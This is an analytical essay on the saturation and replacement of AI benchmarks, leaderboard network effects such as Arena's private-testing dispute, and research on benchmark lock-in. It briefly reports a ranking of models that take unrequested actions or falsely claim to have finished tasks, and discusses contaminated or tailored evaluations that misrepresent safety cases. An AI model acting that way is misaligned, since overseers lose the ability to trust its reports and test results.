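Developers took between one and two years to replace MMLU as a headline test. By July 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 had scored 88.7%, 88.7% and 88.6%, too close for the test to help anyone choose between them. OpenAI still reported GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% nine months later. The assessment of Indian models found that by mid-2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported MMLU for its new leading model. Anthropic had included a translated version as late as April.

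GPQA Diamond also stayed in use after it could no longer separate the leading models. In Anthropic's comparison for the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, the best generally available models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored 94.2%, 94.3% and 94.4%, a spread of less than half of one question. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its combined index on 4 September because it was saturated. In January, the company had dropped three other tests that VentureBeat described as staples of AI companies' marketing, including MMLU-Pro.

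These delays are short compared with the delay in replacing BLEU, but while they last, readers can mistake a tie on an old test for evidence that the models are equally good.

### Safety tests that can no longer rule out a danger

Developers also use tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. If a model fails at every step of a dangerous task, its developer has some reason to think it can't do the whole task. A high score removes that reassurance, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the real task may be much harder than the test. When a safety test saturates, the developer can't simply wait for a better one, as it could with a product test, because it needs an answer before releasing the model.

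Anthropic has reached this point in several areas. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could do so.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomous AI research, so these could no longer help rule out the next level of risk. It reported the scores for completeness and expected to drop the tests. It based its decision about the model's risk level mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The model had also saturated the company's cybersecurity tests, scoring close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

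The survey covered the ability that mattered, which the saturated tests no longer measured. But it was small, its respondents were company employees, and nobody outside the company could repeat it. Replacing a safety test is slower than replacing a headline test because the new tasks must resemble long, dangerous projects, and because no developer can advertise a high score on them.

Hidden tests that reject correct fixes make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Contamination makes it look more capable, and so less safe. These errors may not cancel out, and OpenAI warned in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that such flaws can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

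### Why developers could switch quickly

Old scores soon become less useful to AI developers, because a company launching a model mostly needs to compare it with its predecessor and a few current rivals. A translation researcher in 2019, by contrast, might have wanted to compare a system with several years of published results. Half a dozen results on a new test may therefore be enough for AI developers, whereas the new test in the worked example of lock-in had to make up for 100 earlier papers.

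Those results are also fairly easy to get. Developers sell access to their models, so anyone can run most of the competing models on a new test without rebuilding them. HLE's answers are short enough for a small language model to mark. Other tests cost more. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends billions on computing.

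The makers of several old tests also worked on the replacements. The team behind GLUE made SuperGLUE, Dan Hendrycks led the work on MMLU and helped create HLE, and SWE-bench's creators worked with OpenAI on the Verified version. Farrell and Saloner showed that uncertainty about what others will do can keep people from making a switch they all want. A successor from the same makers reduces the uncertainty about which test to choose, and it usually comes with scores for well-known models.

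It's harder to tell how much it mattered that there were only a few large developers. They could have agreed on a switch more easily than thousands of academic authors, but they didn't switch together when OpenAI called for dropping SWE-bench Verified. They didn't need to, because each could report both the old test and the new one for as long as it liked. Many customers and journalists also began following language models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and had no attachment to GLUE or SuperGLUE. This probably made new tests easier to introduce, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

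Developers also gain from switching tests, because a new test may bring better publicity. A rise from 94.2% to 94.4% adds little to a launch, while a test on which scores can climb from 23% to 80% in eight months gives a company progress to announce. Academic authors, by contrast, risk a reviewer's complaint when they change tests. Developers have this incentive to switch even if the new test is no more valid than the old one, as SWE-Bench Pro's brief use as a headline test suggests.

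### Whether the new tests are different in kind

Most general tests since MMLU have kept its basic form, a fixed set of academic questions with known answers and a percentage score. MMLU-Pro has more answer options, GPQA Diamond has harder questions, and HLE adds short written answers and images. Scale Labs cautions that a high HLE score alone would not show that a model can do research independently. A field could replace such tests every two years and still learn little about how models handle work that takes days and has no single right answer.

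Programming tests have changed more. SWE-bench tested models on work inside real projects. According to its website, its creators have since released ProgramBench, in which models write complete programs from scratch. FrontierCode, a private test, measures whether the people who maintain a project would accept the model's change. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that professionals wrote from their own work, and trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. These tests come closer to the work that customers want done, but they cost more to build and mark, and scores that depend on human judgement are harder for others to reproduce.

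### Whether developers choose tests that flatter them

Developers decide which scores to publish, and Wohnig and colleagues warn that they can highlight the tasks on which their models do best. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified could look like an example, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 80.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%.

The evidence for that reading is weak. The difference was only about five tasks out of 500, and OpenAI published proof that its own model had seen some of the answers. It also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after a similar audit. Self-interest might still have led OpenAI to look harder for faults in a test it was losing, and what it published can't establish its motives. Measuring selective reporting would require the scores that developers obtained but left out, or results from outsiders who run the same tests on every model.

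Launch announcements now also feature achievements that don't fit in a results table. Anthropic opened its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 with large software migrations, three working electronic devices, two solved problems in black hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. These are better evidence of useful ability than a few more points on an exam. But as with the demonstrations that came before shared tests, the company picks the examples, and readers can't tell how often the model failed at similar tasks.

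## Public leaderboards as platforms with network effects

AI companies choose which scores to announce, but customers, journalists and investors also look at public leaderboards, where one organisation ranks models from many developers. These leaderboards have their own network effect, because a leaderboard with more readers attracts more submissions from developers, which makes it more useful to readers who want to compare all the models they are considering. Reiter (2025) observed that by 2025 a high position was worth substantial money to developers, especially from investors.

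Leaderboards also need more upkeep than test sets, which people can use for decades after release at no cost to anyone else. A leaderboard needs an operator who keeps paying for computing and repairs. That operator can also change what the leaderboard measures, or close it.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later went by the name LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which sports statisticians use to rate players who have not all met each other. On Arena's scale,

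chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over its opponent should win 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%. If a model faces opponents of similar strength, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly 680 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about ±22 points after 1,000 votes, ±11 after 4,000 and ±5 after 16,000.

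Voters therefore add a third feedback loop to the two between developers and readers. More votes make the ranking finer-grained, which attracts readers and then developers, whose new models attract more voters. According to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, 5 million people a month grade models on the site for free because they want to try unreleased ones. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

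Each additional voter adds less precision, however. A rival site with half as many votes per model would have margins of error only about 40% wider, so precision alone would not give Arena the whole market. The rival's harder task would be persuading the leading developers to send it their unreleased models.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether large companies had an unfair advantage on the site. It combined records of 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

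Their most serious complaint was that some companies privately tested several anonymous versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. They identified the versions by asking each one which company had made it, a method that TechCrunch points out isn't foolproof. But Sara Hooker, one of the researchers, said LMArena hadn't disputed the findings when the group shared them.

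Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a company tests versions of equal quality and each score has a random error. On average, the best score will exceed the true one by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error with 10 versions and 2.2 with 50. After 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would gain about 14 points by luck.

Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, reporting about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the noise in a few thousand votes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come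 in.

Cohere also ran a real experiment, submitting two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. They do overlap, but a company that can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

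If versions really differ, private testing helps a company find the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, but pleasing voters is only part of being a good model. New votes would remove a gain that came from luck, but not one that came from tailoring a model to voters. In April 2025 LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. LMArena also promised to add the version that Meta had released to the public (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

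The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every request that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of contests that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

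To measure how much the data helped, they trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, where GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a Llama model.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
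| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, didn't improve. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the experiment can't show how far a model would rise on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might weaken for models trained on this kind of request. MMLU could miss a real improvement in conversation, so the flat score doesn't prove that the gain was useless. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data help a model answer Arena users. Requests also recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

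Part of the dispute about data is over which models to call open. LMArena says open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity and that Singh and colleagues put the share at 8.8%. Their study reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights, or 38.6% in total.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model keeps a score based on old requests, while the requests users send change. English requests fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. In a simulation where four models competed as requests shifted from one task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

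### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Developers see private results and can withdraw a version |
| Set a public limit on private versions | Not adopted. Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
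| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | Not adopted |
| Choose models for contests fairly | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena also labels a score as preliminary if voters rated the model before its release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive, to address luck in private testing. To address the problem seen with Llama 4, it requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies can still use private tests to find out what voters like, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests.

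Arena kept growing despite the dispute. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

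Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. A podcast summary, TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, calls it "the de facto public leaderboard" for the most advanced language models and says it influences funding and launches. When Arena announced the October investment, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check AI in real use. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena also introduced a ranking of how often models take unrequested actions, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task.

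This growth does not prove lock-in, because users may think the new rules are good enough. Cohere's behaviour is better evidence of a network effect. Its researchers complained to the organisers in November 2024, yet the company submitted two more models in March 2025. A developer that distrusts the ranking may still lose more by staying off it than by taking part.

### Two hubs that closed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Its staff had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce because developers chose whatever set-up suited their own models. The leaderboard tested every model with the same set-up and let anyone submit one. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports more than 2 million visitors in ten months and about 300,000 active users a month.

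In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard at once. Models had reached the human baseline on three of the old tests, including MMLU, and some developers had trained on two others. Hugging Face archived the old results and began running models on six harder tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. It had already evaluated more than 7,400 models, so it gave priority to popular ones. Because Hugging Face changed the tests for everyone and produced the new scores itself, no user of the tests had to switch before the others.

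The work continued after the change. In February 2025 the company re-scored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct mathematical answers when they were written in an unexpected format. Some models moved more than 200 places, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) describe thousands of user discussions about the leaderboard, many of them about problems such as failed evaluations and outdated scores.

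burtenshaw, a member of Hugging Face's staff, announced on 14 March 2025 that the leaderboard had retired. The post recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look for the best model, and specialist leaderboards for systems such as agents and vision models. It argued that sharing the work would be more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. Hugging Face's evaluation team now helps other people build leaderboards, as Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* explains.

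Readers could easily follow this advice, but small developers had more trouble. One developer replied that the remaining leaderboards featured the big providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own. Arena could replace the old leaderboard for someone choosing a model, but not for a hobbyist who wanted a free score for a new model.

Papers With Code, which supplied many of the counts of benchmark use, closed more abruptly. Meta owned the site, which shut down on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026). Users saw error messages, and within days the address led to a Hugging Face page of popular papers. CodeSOTA, which is trying to attract the old site's users, counts 9,327 lost leaderboards. It says Meta gave no notice and reports no stated reason for the closure.

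Hugging Face's page helps people find papers and code but doesn't replace the full set of leaderboards. Coursera describes two archives that preserve the old data, neither of which has added a result since July 2025. In June 2026 Niels, who works at Hugging Face, presented a revival that uses AI agents to extract results from papers. At that point it covered only selected high-impact papers, and Niels was checking the results himself.

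Both hubs closed while people were still using them. Network effects can keep users on a platform, but its owner can still stop funding it. Arena's sales make a similar closure less likely, although its chief executive acknowledges that customers pay according to use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

### An index that changes its contents

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. It runs the models itself, so it can replace a test without waiting for developers to report new results. But changing the index makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. When Artificial Analysis removed the saturated GPQA Diamond in version 4.2, on 4 September 2026, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches.

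Artificial Analysis (2026) made a larger change on 27 October, when it introduced version 5 and a separate index for tracking progress over time. Four existing tests made up 35% of the weight in version 5, revised versions of older tests, including HLE-Diamond, made up another 35%, and two new tests made up 30%. Tests with private questions or answers had 60% of the weight, up from 40% in version 4.2. The aim was to make it harder for developers to prepare for the test. Private tests may or may not also last longer.

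Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, immediately fell from fourth place to ninth in the ranking, Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. Artificial Analysis treated Kimi as the best open model, although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. On that basis, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. If only models that people could already download are counted as open, the gap was 26 points in version 5, up from 12 in a report that Pearl quotes from shortly before the change.

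One explanation is that Kimi's developers had prepared it for public tests and the private ones exposed this. The detailed results only partly support that. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when version 5 launched, beat Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of research tasks. These have weights of 10% and 15%, so together they account for

31 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.15 = 6.85

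of the 12 points between the two models. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both tests as public. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another explanation, which Pearl reports: Chinese laboratories have not made mathematics and science a priority. On the other hand, Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that was already in the index. This could reflect preparation for a familiar test or real strength in that kind of work. The change in the gap therefore can't be read as a measure of how much open models had gained from public tests.

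The weights matter among the top models too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in version 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus led by 4 points on the coding test FrontierCode, and Astra led by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 12.5% of the total weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would have erased a one-point lead. No set of weights is right for every user, though Artificial Analysis calls its index the most useful single comparison of language models.

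### Whether lock-in has moved to the ranking bodies

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon one day after version 5 of the index came out, and cited the model's first place on it in the second sentence of the announcement. Translation researchers took many years to move away from BLEU, but a ranking body can organise such a move overnight because it chooses the new test, runs the old systems on it and already has the readers.

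This makes lock-in to any one test much weaker, at least for the models the ranking bodies cover. But it also gives the operators more power over what counts as progress. If developers compete for first place on an index, a change in its weights can alter their priorities. Pearl points out that Artificial Analysis is a young private company, not a standards body. Users have no vote on its choices.

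Private tests increase this dependence. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, another company's test, because the tasks were public. Keeping questions private protects a test from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. An operator could reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the questions in confidence.

There is less evidence that users are locked into one ranking body. Zhao and colleagues found 1,045 leaderboards for large general-purpose models. Many were neglected, and the team excluded 101 of the 379 it had found on Hugging Face because they didn't work. Still, anyone can start a new one. Some people copied Arena's leaderboard, but copying the scores doesn't give them Arena's voters or its access to unreleased models.

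Developers can also appear on several leaderboards at once, and readers can consult more than one. Arena measures what people prefer, while the Intelligence Index mainly measures whether models complete set tasks, so the two have coexisted. Strict lock-in would require a leaderboard that users would all prefer to the current one but that none would join alone, and nobody seems to have shown that such a leaderboard exists. The strongest case for lock-in would be a rival to Arena with fairer rules for private testing, because it would need voters to attract developers and developers to attract voters.

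## What researchers and sociologists say about why benchmarks persist

Some investigators have asked researchers why they choose the benchmarks they do, because counts of benchmark use can't show their reasons. Others have used interviews and history to argue that AI research is locked into benchmarking itself, whichever tests are popular.

### A survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022. The analysis covered 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met this condition. Respondents said whether they agreed that "the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks", then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

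Respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in benchmarks. Farrell and Saloner showed that this kind of ignorance can keep a group on a bad standard. Published criticism of benchmarks was plentiful by 2022, but researchers apparently still didn't know how many of their colleagues agreed with it. Michael and colleagues point out that such mistakes can change what people work on. For instance, a junior researcher may avoid an important topic because reviewers seem unlikely to value it.

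The mistake may be smaller than it looks. Respondents guessed the opinions of active NLP researchers in general, but their guesses could only be compared with the answers of people who volunteered. If critics of the field were more likely to take part, respondents could have judged their colleagues correctly and still appeared to be wrong. The sample also overrepresented the United States, which accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. Someone who thinks researchers chase scores too much may still want shared tests, so the survey doesn't measure how many people would give up a particular benchmark.

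### The reasons people give

Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked well-known researchers, for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, whether the field was moving beyond academic benchmarks, and six replied. Kyunghyun Cho blamed laziness and cost for the continued use of simple scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. He wrote that better evaluation methods are harder to build and run, so fewer people adopt them.

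Cho knows the field well and was presumably sincere, but cost can't be the main reason BLEU survived before 2020, because translation researchers also ignored free metrics that were almost as easy to run.

Researchers often complain about reviewers. In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a small experiment that isolates one mechanism looks less serious than a large system with a higher score. He urges reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it sets no new record. He supports his claim with an argument about incentives. A count of review reports would test it better by showing how often reviewers ask for a familiar benchmark and what happens to papers that don't have one.

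Benchmarks may persist partly because some people enjoy working on them. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes Liberman's remark that repeated cycles of training and testing are "addictive", like gambling. The researcher changes something, runs the test and gets a clear answer at once. This attraction doesn't depend on how many other people use the test, so it could sustain a benchmark without a network effect. Campolo adds that researchers can use scores to settle arguments, which is valuable in a field with a long history of bitter disputes.

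*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that model builders highlight and concludes that they serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Many of these tests claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning but consist mostly of science and engineering questions, especially mathematics. The marketing motive is an inference, and companies are unlikely to volunteer it. Mathematical answers are also easy to mark, which would be reason enough to use them.

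The interviewers for *More than Marketing?* (2024) asked people how they used benchmarks in their jobs, which decisions the results informed, and whether they would like to use benchmarks more or less often. Questions about particular decisions reveal more than questions about opinions. Someone who regularly uses a benchmark, would rather use it less, and can't name a decision that depends on it is probably responding to someone else's expectations.

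### Koch and Peterson's history of a monoculture

Koch and Peterson make the best-developed case that the whole field is locked in. They interviewed 45 people, including government programme managers, the inventors of early learning algorithms and critics of today's methods. They also searched archives and tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

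Their history has three periods. In the first, which lasted until the late 1980s, rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no accepted way to settle the matter. DARPA gave leading researchers grants with few demands attached, starting with $2.2 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. According to a history DARPA commissioned, its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied on clues such as how nervous a speaker seemed.

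Benchmarks then settled some of these disputes. In the first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and a year later it won easily. Linguists had dismissed such systems as "dumb engineering". Researchers still judged methods by more than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Theorists also valued simplicity and fast computation. Several families of methods were about equally accurate, and each was popular for a time.

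The third period began when AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013. Larger networks and more data reliably produced higher scores, so the safest career choice was to make small improvements to the best existing system. Tables of accuracy largely replaced learning curves. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. The field makes large gains but neglects methods that are easier to explain or need less data and electricity.

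*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a retitled version of the study, adds a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which favors large networks. Those networks are so hard to understand that reviewers struggle to judge them by anything but accuracy, so the field comes to depend on benchmarks even more. Benchmarks and large networks make each other harder to replace, as keyboards and typists do in David's example.

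The interviews are good evidence that people reasoned this way. A scientist at Apple described adding data and computing power as the path of least resistance, because some improvement is guaranteed. But a company would find that attractive even if nobody published a leaderboard. Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks were only one cause, alongside cheap computing, large datasets and corporate money. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. The people interviewed can't say how the field would have developed with the same money and different tests.

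The paper counts are also inconclusive. After 2013, the amount of research on the other approaches stayed roughly level while the field grew, which Koch and Peterson reasonably treat as a loss of relevance. But scientists also drop weaker methods in fields without leaderboards, so the timing fits either a harmful narrowing or an ordinary change of mind. Benchmarks reached speech and language research before computer vision, so if they cause narrowing, speech and language research should have narrowed first, other things being equal. Comparing when each area narrowed would give stronger evidence than a single history of the whole field.

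### Machine learning as a sport

Orr and Kang compare a benchmark to a basketball court, whose standard markings make a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans. Their clearest example of how competition affects research is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings, and more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part.

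A team reached the target in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. Predicting how many stars people would give a film had also become less important, because Netflix had started streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished.

The contestants kept pursuing an outdated target because the rules and prize money were fixed, which is not lock-in in the economists' sense. Netflix itself abandoned the target easily because it owned the test, had a better source of information and did not need anyone else to move first. The episode is better evidence of how far a score can drift from its purpose while thousands of people compete over it.

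### The comparison with IQ tests

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that a test can help produce the differences it measures. For example, if a school gives more resources to children with high IQ scores, those children may do better on later tests because of the resources, and the first test will seem to have predicted their success.

Benchmarks may also lock in methods. A method that scores well attracts researchers, money, software and suitable hardware, which raise its later scores, while methods that score badly get none of this support and fall further behind. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li observe that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with probabilities, would perform with the same investment as neural networks.

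Researchers can partly correct for this by giving each method an equal budget for computing and tuning, but they can't easily correct for the years that thousands of people have already spent improving neural networks. Neglect is probably not the only reason the rival methods fell behind, since Koch and Peterson report that they could not exploit large datasets and graphics processors as well as neural networks could. Any account of the loop also has to explain how, in 2012, an approach that had attracted less interest for years beat the favourites on a prominent test.

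### Ideas that score badly at first

In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks make it harder to keep ideas alive until they become useful, often for a purpose nobody had planned. They borrow the biological term exaptation for this kind of reuse. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors later became part of the ear.

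A new method has to compete with methods that have benefited from years of tuning and purpose-built software, so it may lose its first comparison even if it would be better in the long run. The table gives three examples.

| Idea | Early reception | Later success |
|---|---|---|
| Translation with neural networks | Early systems existed by 1997, but older statistical methods dominated | Became the winning approach in the mid-2010s |
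| LSTM, a network for sequences such as speech | Published in 1997, with few citations at first | Powered voice assistants |
| Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images | A reviewer in 2014 doubted that the paper was strong enough | Among the most cited work in machine learning |

The third example partly counts against the argument. The inventors of generative adversarial networks said they were not claiming to produce better images than existing methods, and the conference accepted their paper anyway. Neural translation did have to wait, but Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed its value. At first, it also lacked the data, computing power and training methods it needed. More sympathetic reviewers could not have supplied these, although more researchers working on it might have developed some of them sooner.

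All three ideas survived, and the list could not include any that disappeared for good. Lotfi and colleagues admit this and compare it to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. That is a sensible reason to spend something on unfashionable research, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or how much of the loss is due to benchmarks.

### Why neural networks lost to support vector machines

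The most important example Lotfi and colleagues give is the decline of neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Many researchers turned to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Lotfi and colleagues say these machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and that this misled the field.

According to Koch and Peterson, neural networks lost favour largely because they were hard to train, and only partly because of their benchmark scores. The training method did not guarantee the best solution, so researchers had to adjust the settings and retrain, on computers that were slow at this kind of work. Results on LeCun's early MNIST leaderboard show that neural networks did not score badly on every benchmark.

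Support vector machines also had better mathematical guarantees, which reviewers valued. Accepting a 2017 award for a 2007 paper, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht fondly recalled the "rigor police" at the NeurIPS conference and compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that ignoring working methods because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. On this account, the criteria that critics of benchmarks want to restore had helped keep neural networks out.

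A field can also abandon a promising idea when it judges work by theory and reputation rather than leaderboards. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not solve certain easy problems. Minsky also resented the publicity that the networks' main advocate was getting. Research on neural networks nearly stopped until the 1980s.

The benchmarks of the 1990s probably did not delay the field by a decade either, because the main ingredients of AlexNet's 2012 win had been available for only three to five years. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and its annual contest began in 2010. AlexNet won that contest with a design close to one from 1989, enlarged from about 10,000 adjustable values to 60 million. Someone might have tried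 graphics processors earlier if neural networks had been more popular.

### The case for benchmarks

The statistician David Donoho attributes much of the field's rapid progress to what he calls "frictionless reproducibility". As Lotfi and colleagues summarise it, researchers who share data and code and compete on common challenges can build on each other's work with very little coordination. Campolo quotes an earlier claim by Donoho that machine learning has succeeded essentially where people applied this system consistently.

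That pattern may arise because shared tests produce progress, or because they are easiest to set up for problems on which progress is easy anyway. Recht favours something like the second explanation. In his commentary on Donoho, he describes machine learning as a huge parallel search that concentrates on goals where small improvements are possible and leaves out the rest.

Hardt sounds more surprised in defending benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advised people to lock test data away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. He accepts the main ethical objections and the charge that benchmarks favour large technology companies, but he also thinks the deep learning revolution was inseparable from ImageNet.

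Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers whom Goldblum and colleagues questioned, recalls that there was a stigma around deep learning and that it took a striking result on a test everyone understood to change people's minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years or never happened.

This claim is about a history that nobody can observe, as is the claim that benchmarks caused good ideas to be abandoned. It also relies on an account that the winners helped to write. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, three leaders of the neural network movement, later named AlexNet as the start of the revolution. Koch and Peterson report that neural networks were also advancing on other image datasets and in language research. Neural networks might therefore have won without the ImageNet contest,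 but those other advances were also largely visible through benchmarks.

Despite these doubts, AlexNet's win in 2012 is strong evidence that benchmarks do not always protect established methods. Its error rate was more than 10 percentage points below that of any entry that used a different kind of method, and most of the field changed direction within a few years. The speech contests of the late 1980s had upset an earlier consensus in the same way. A clear win on a shared test can free a field from an established method because it gives everyone the same reason to switch at the same time.

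A new method can gain acceptance through a contest like ImageNet only if it wins on the measure everyone already uses. A system that is easier to understand but slightly less accurate would gain nothing from entering. AlexNet's ImageNet victory also strengthened the practice of ranking methods by score, so it isn't evidence that the field is free to abandon that practice.

### Whether researchers could give up ranking

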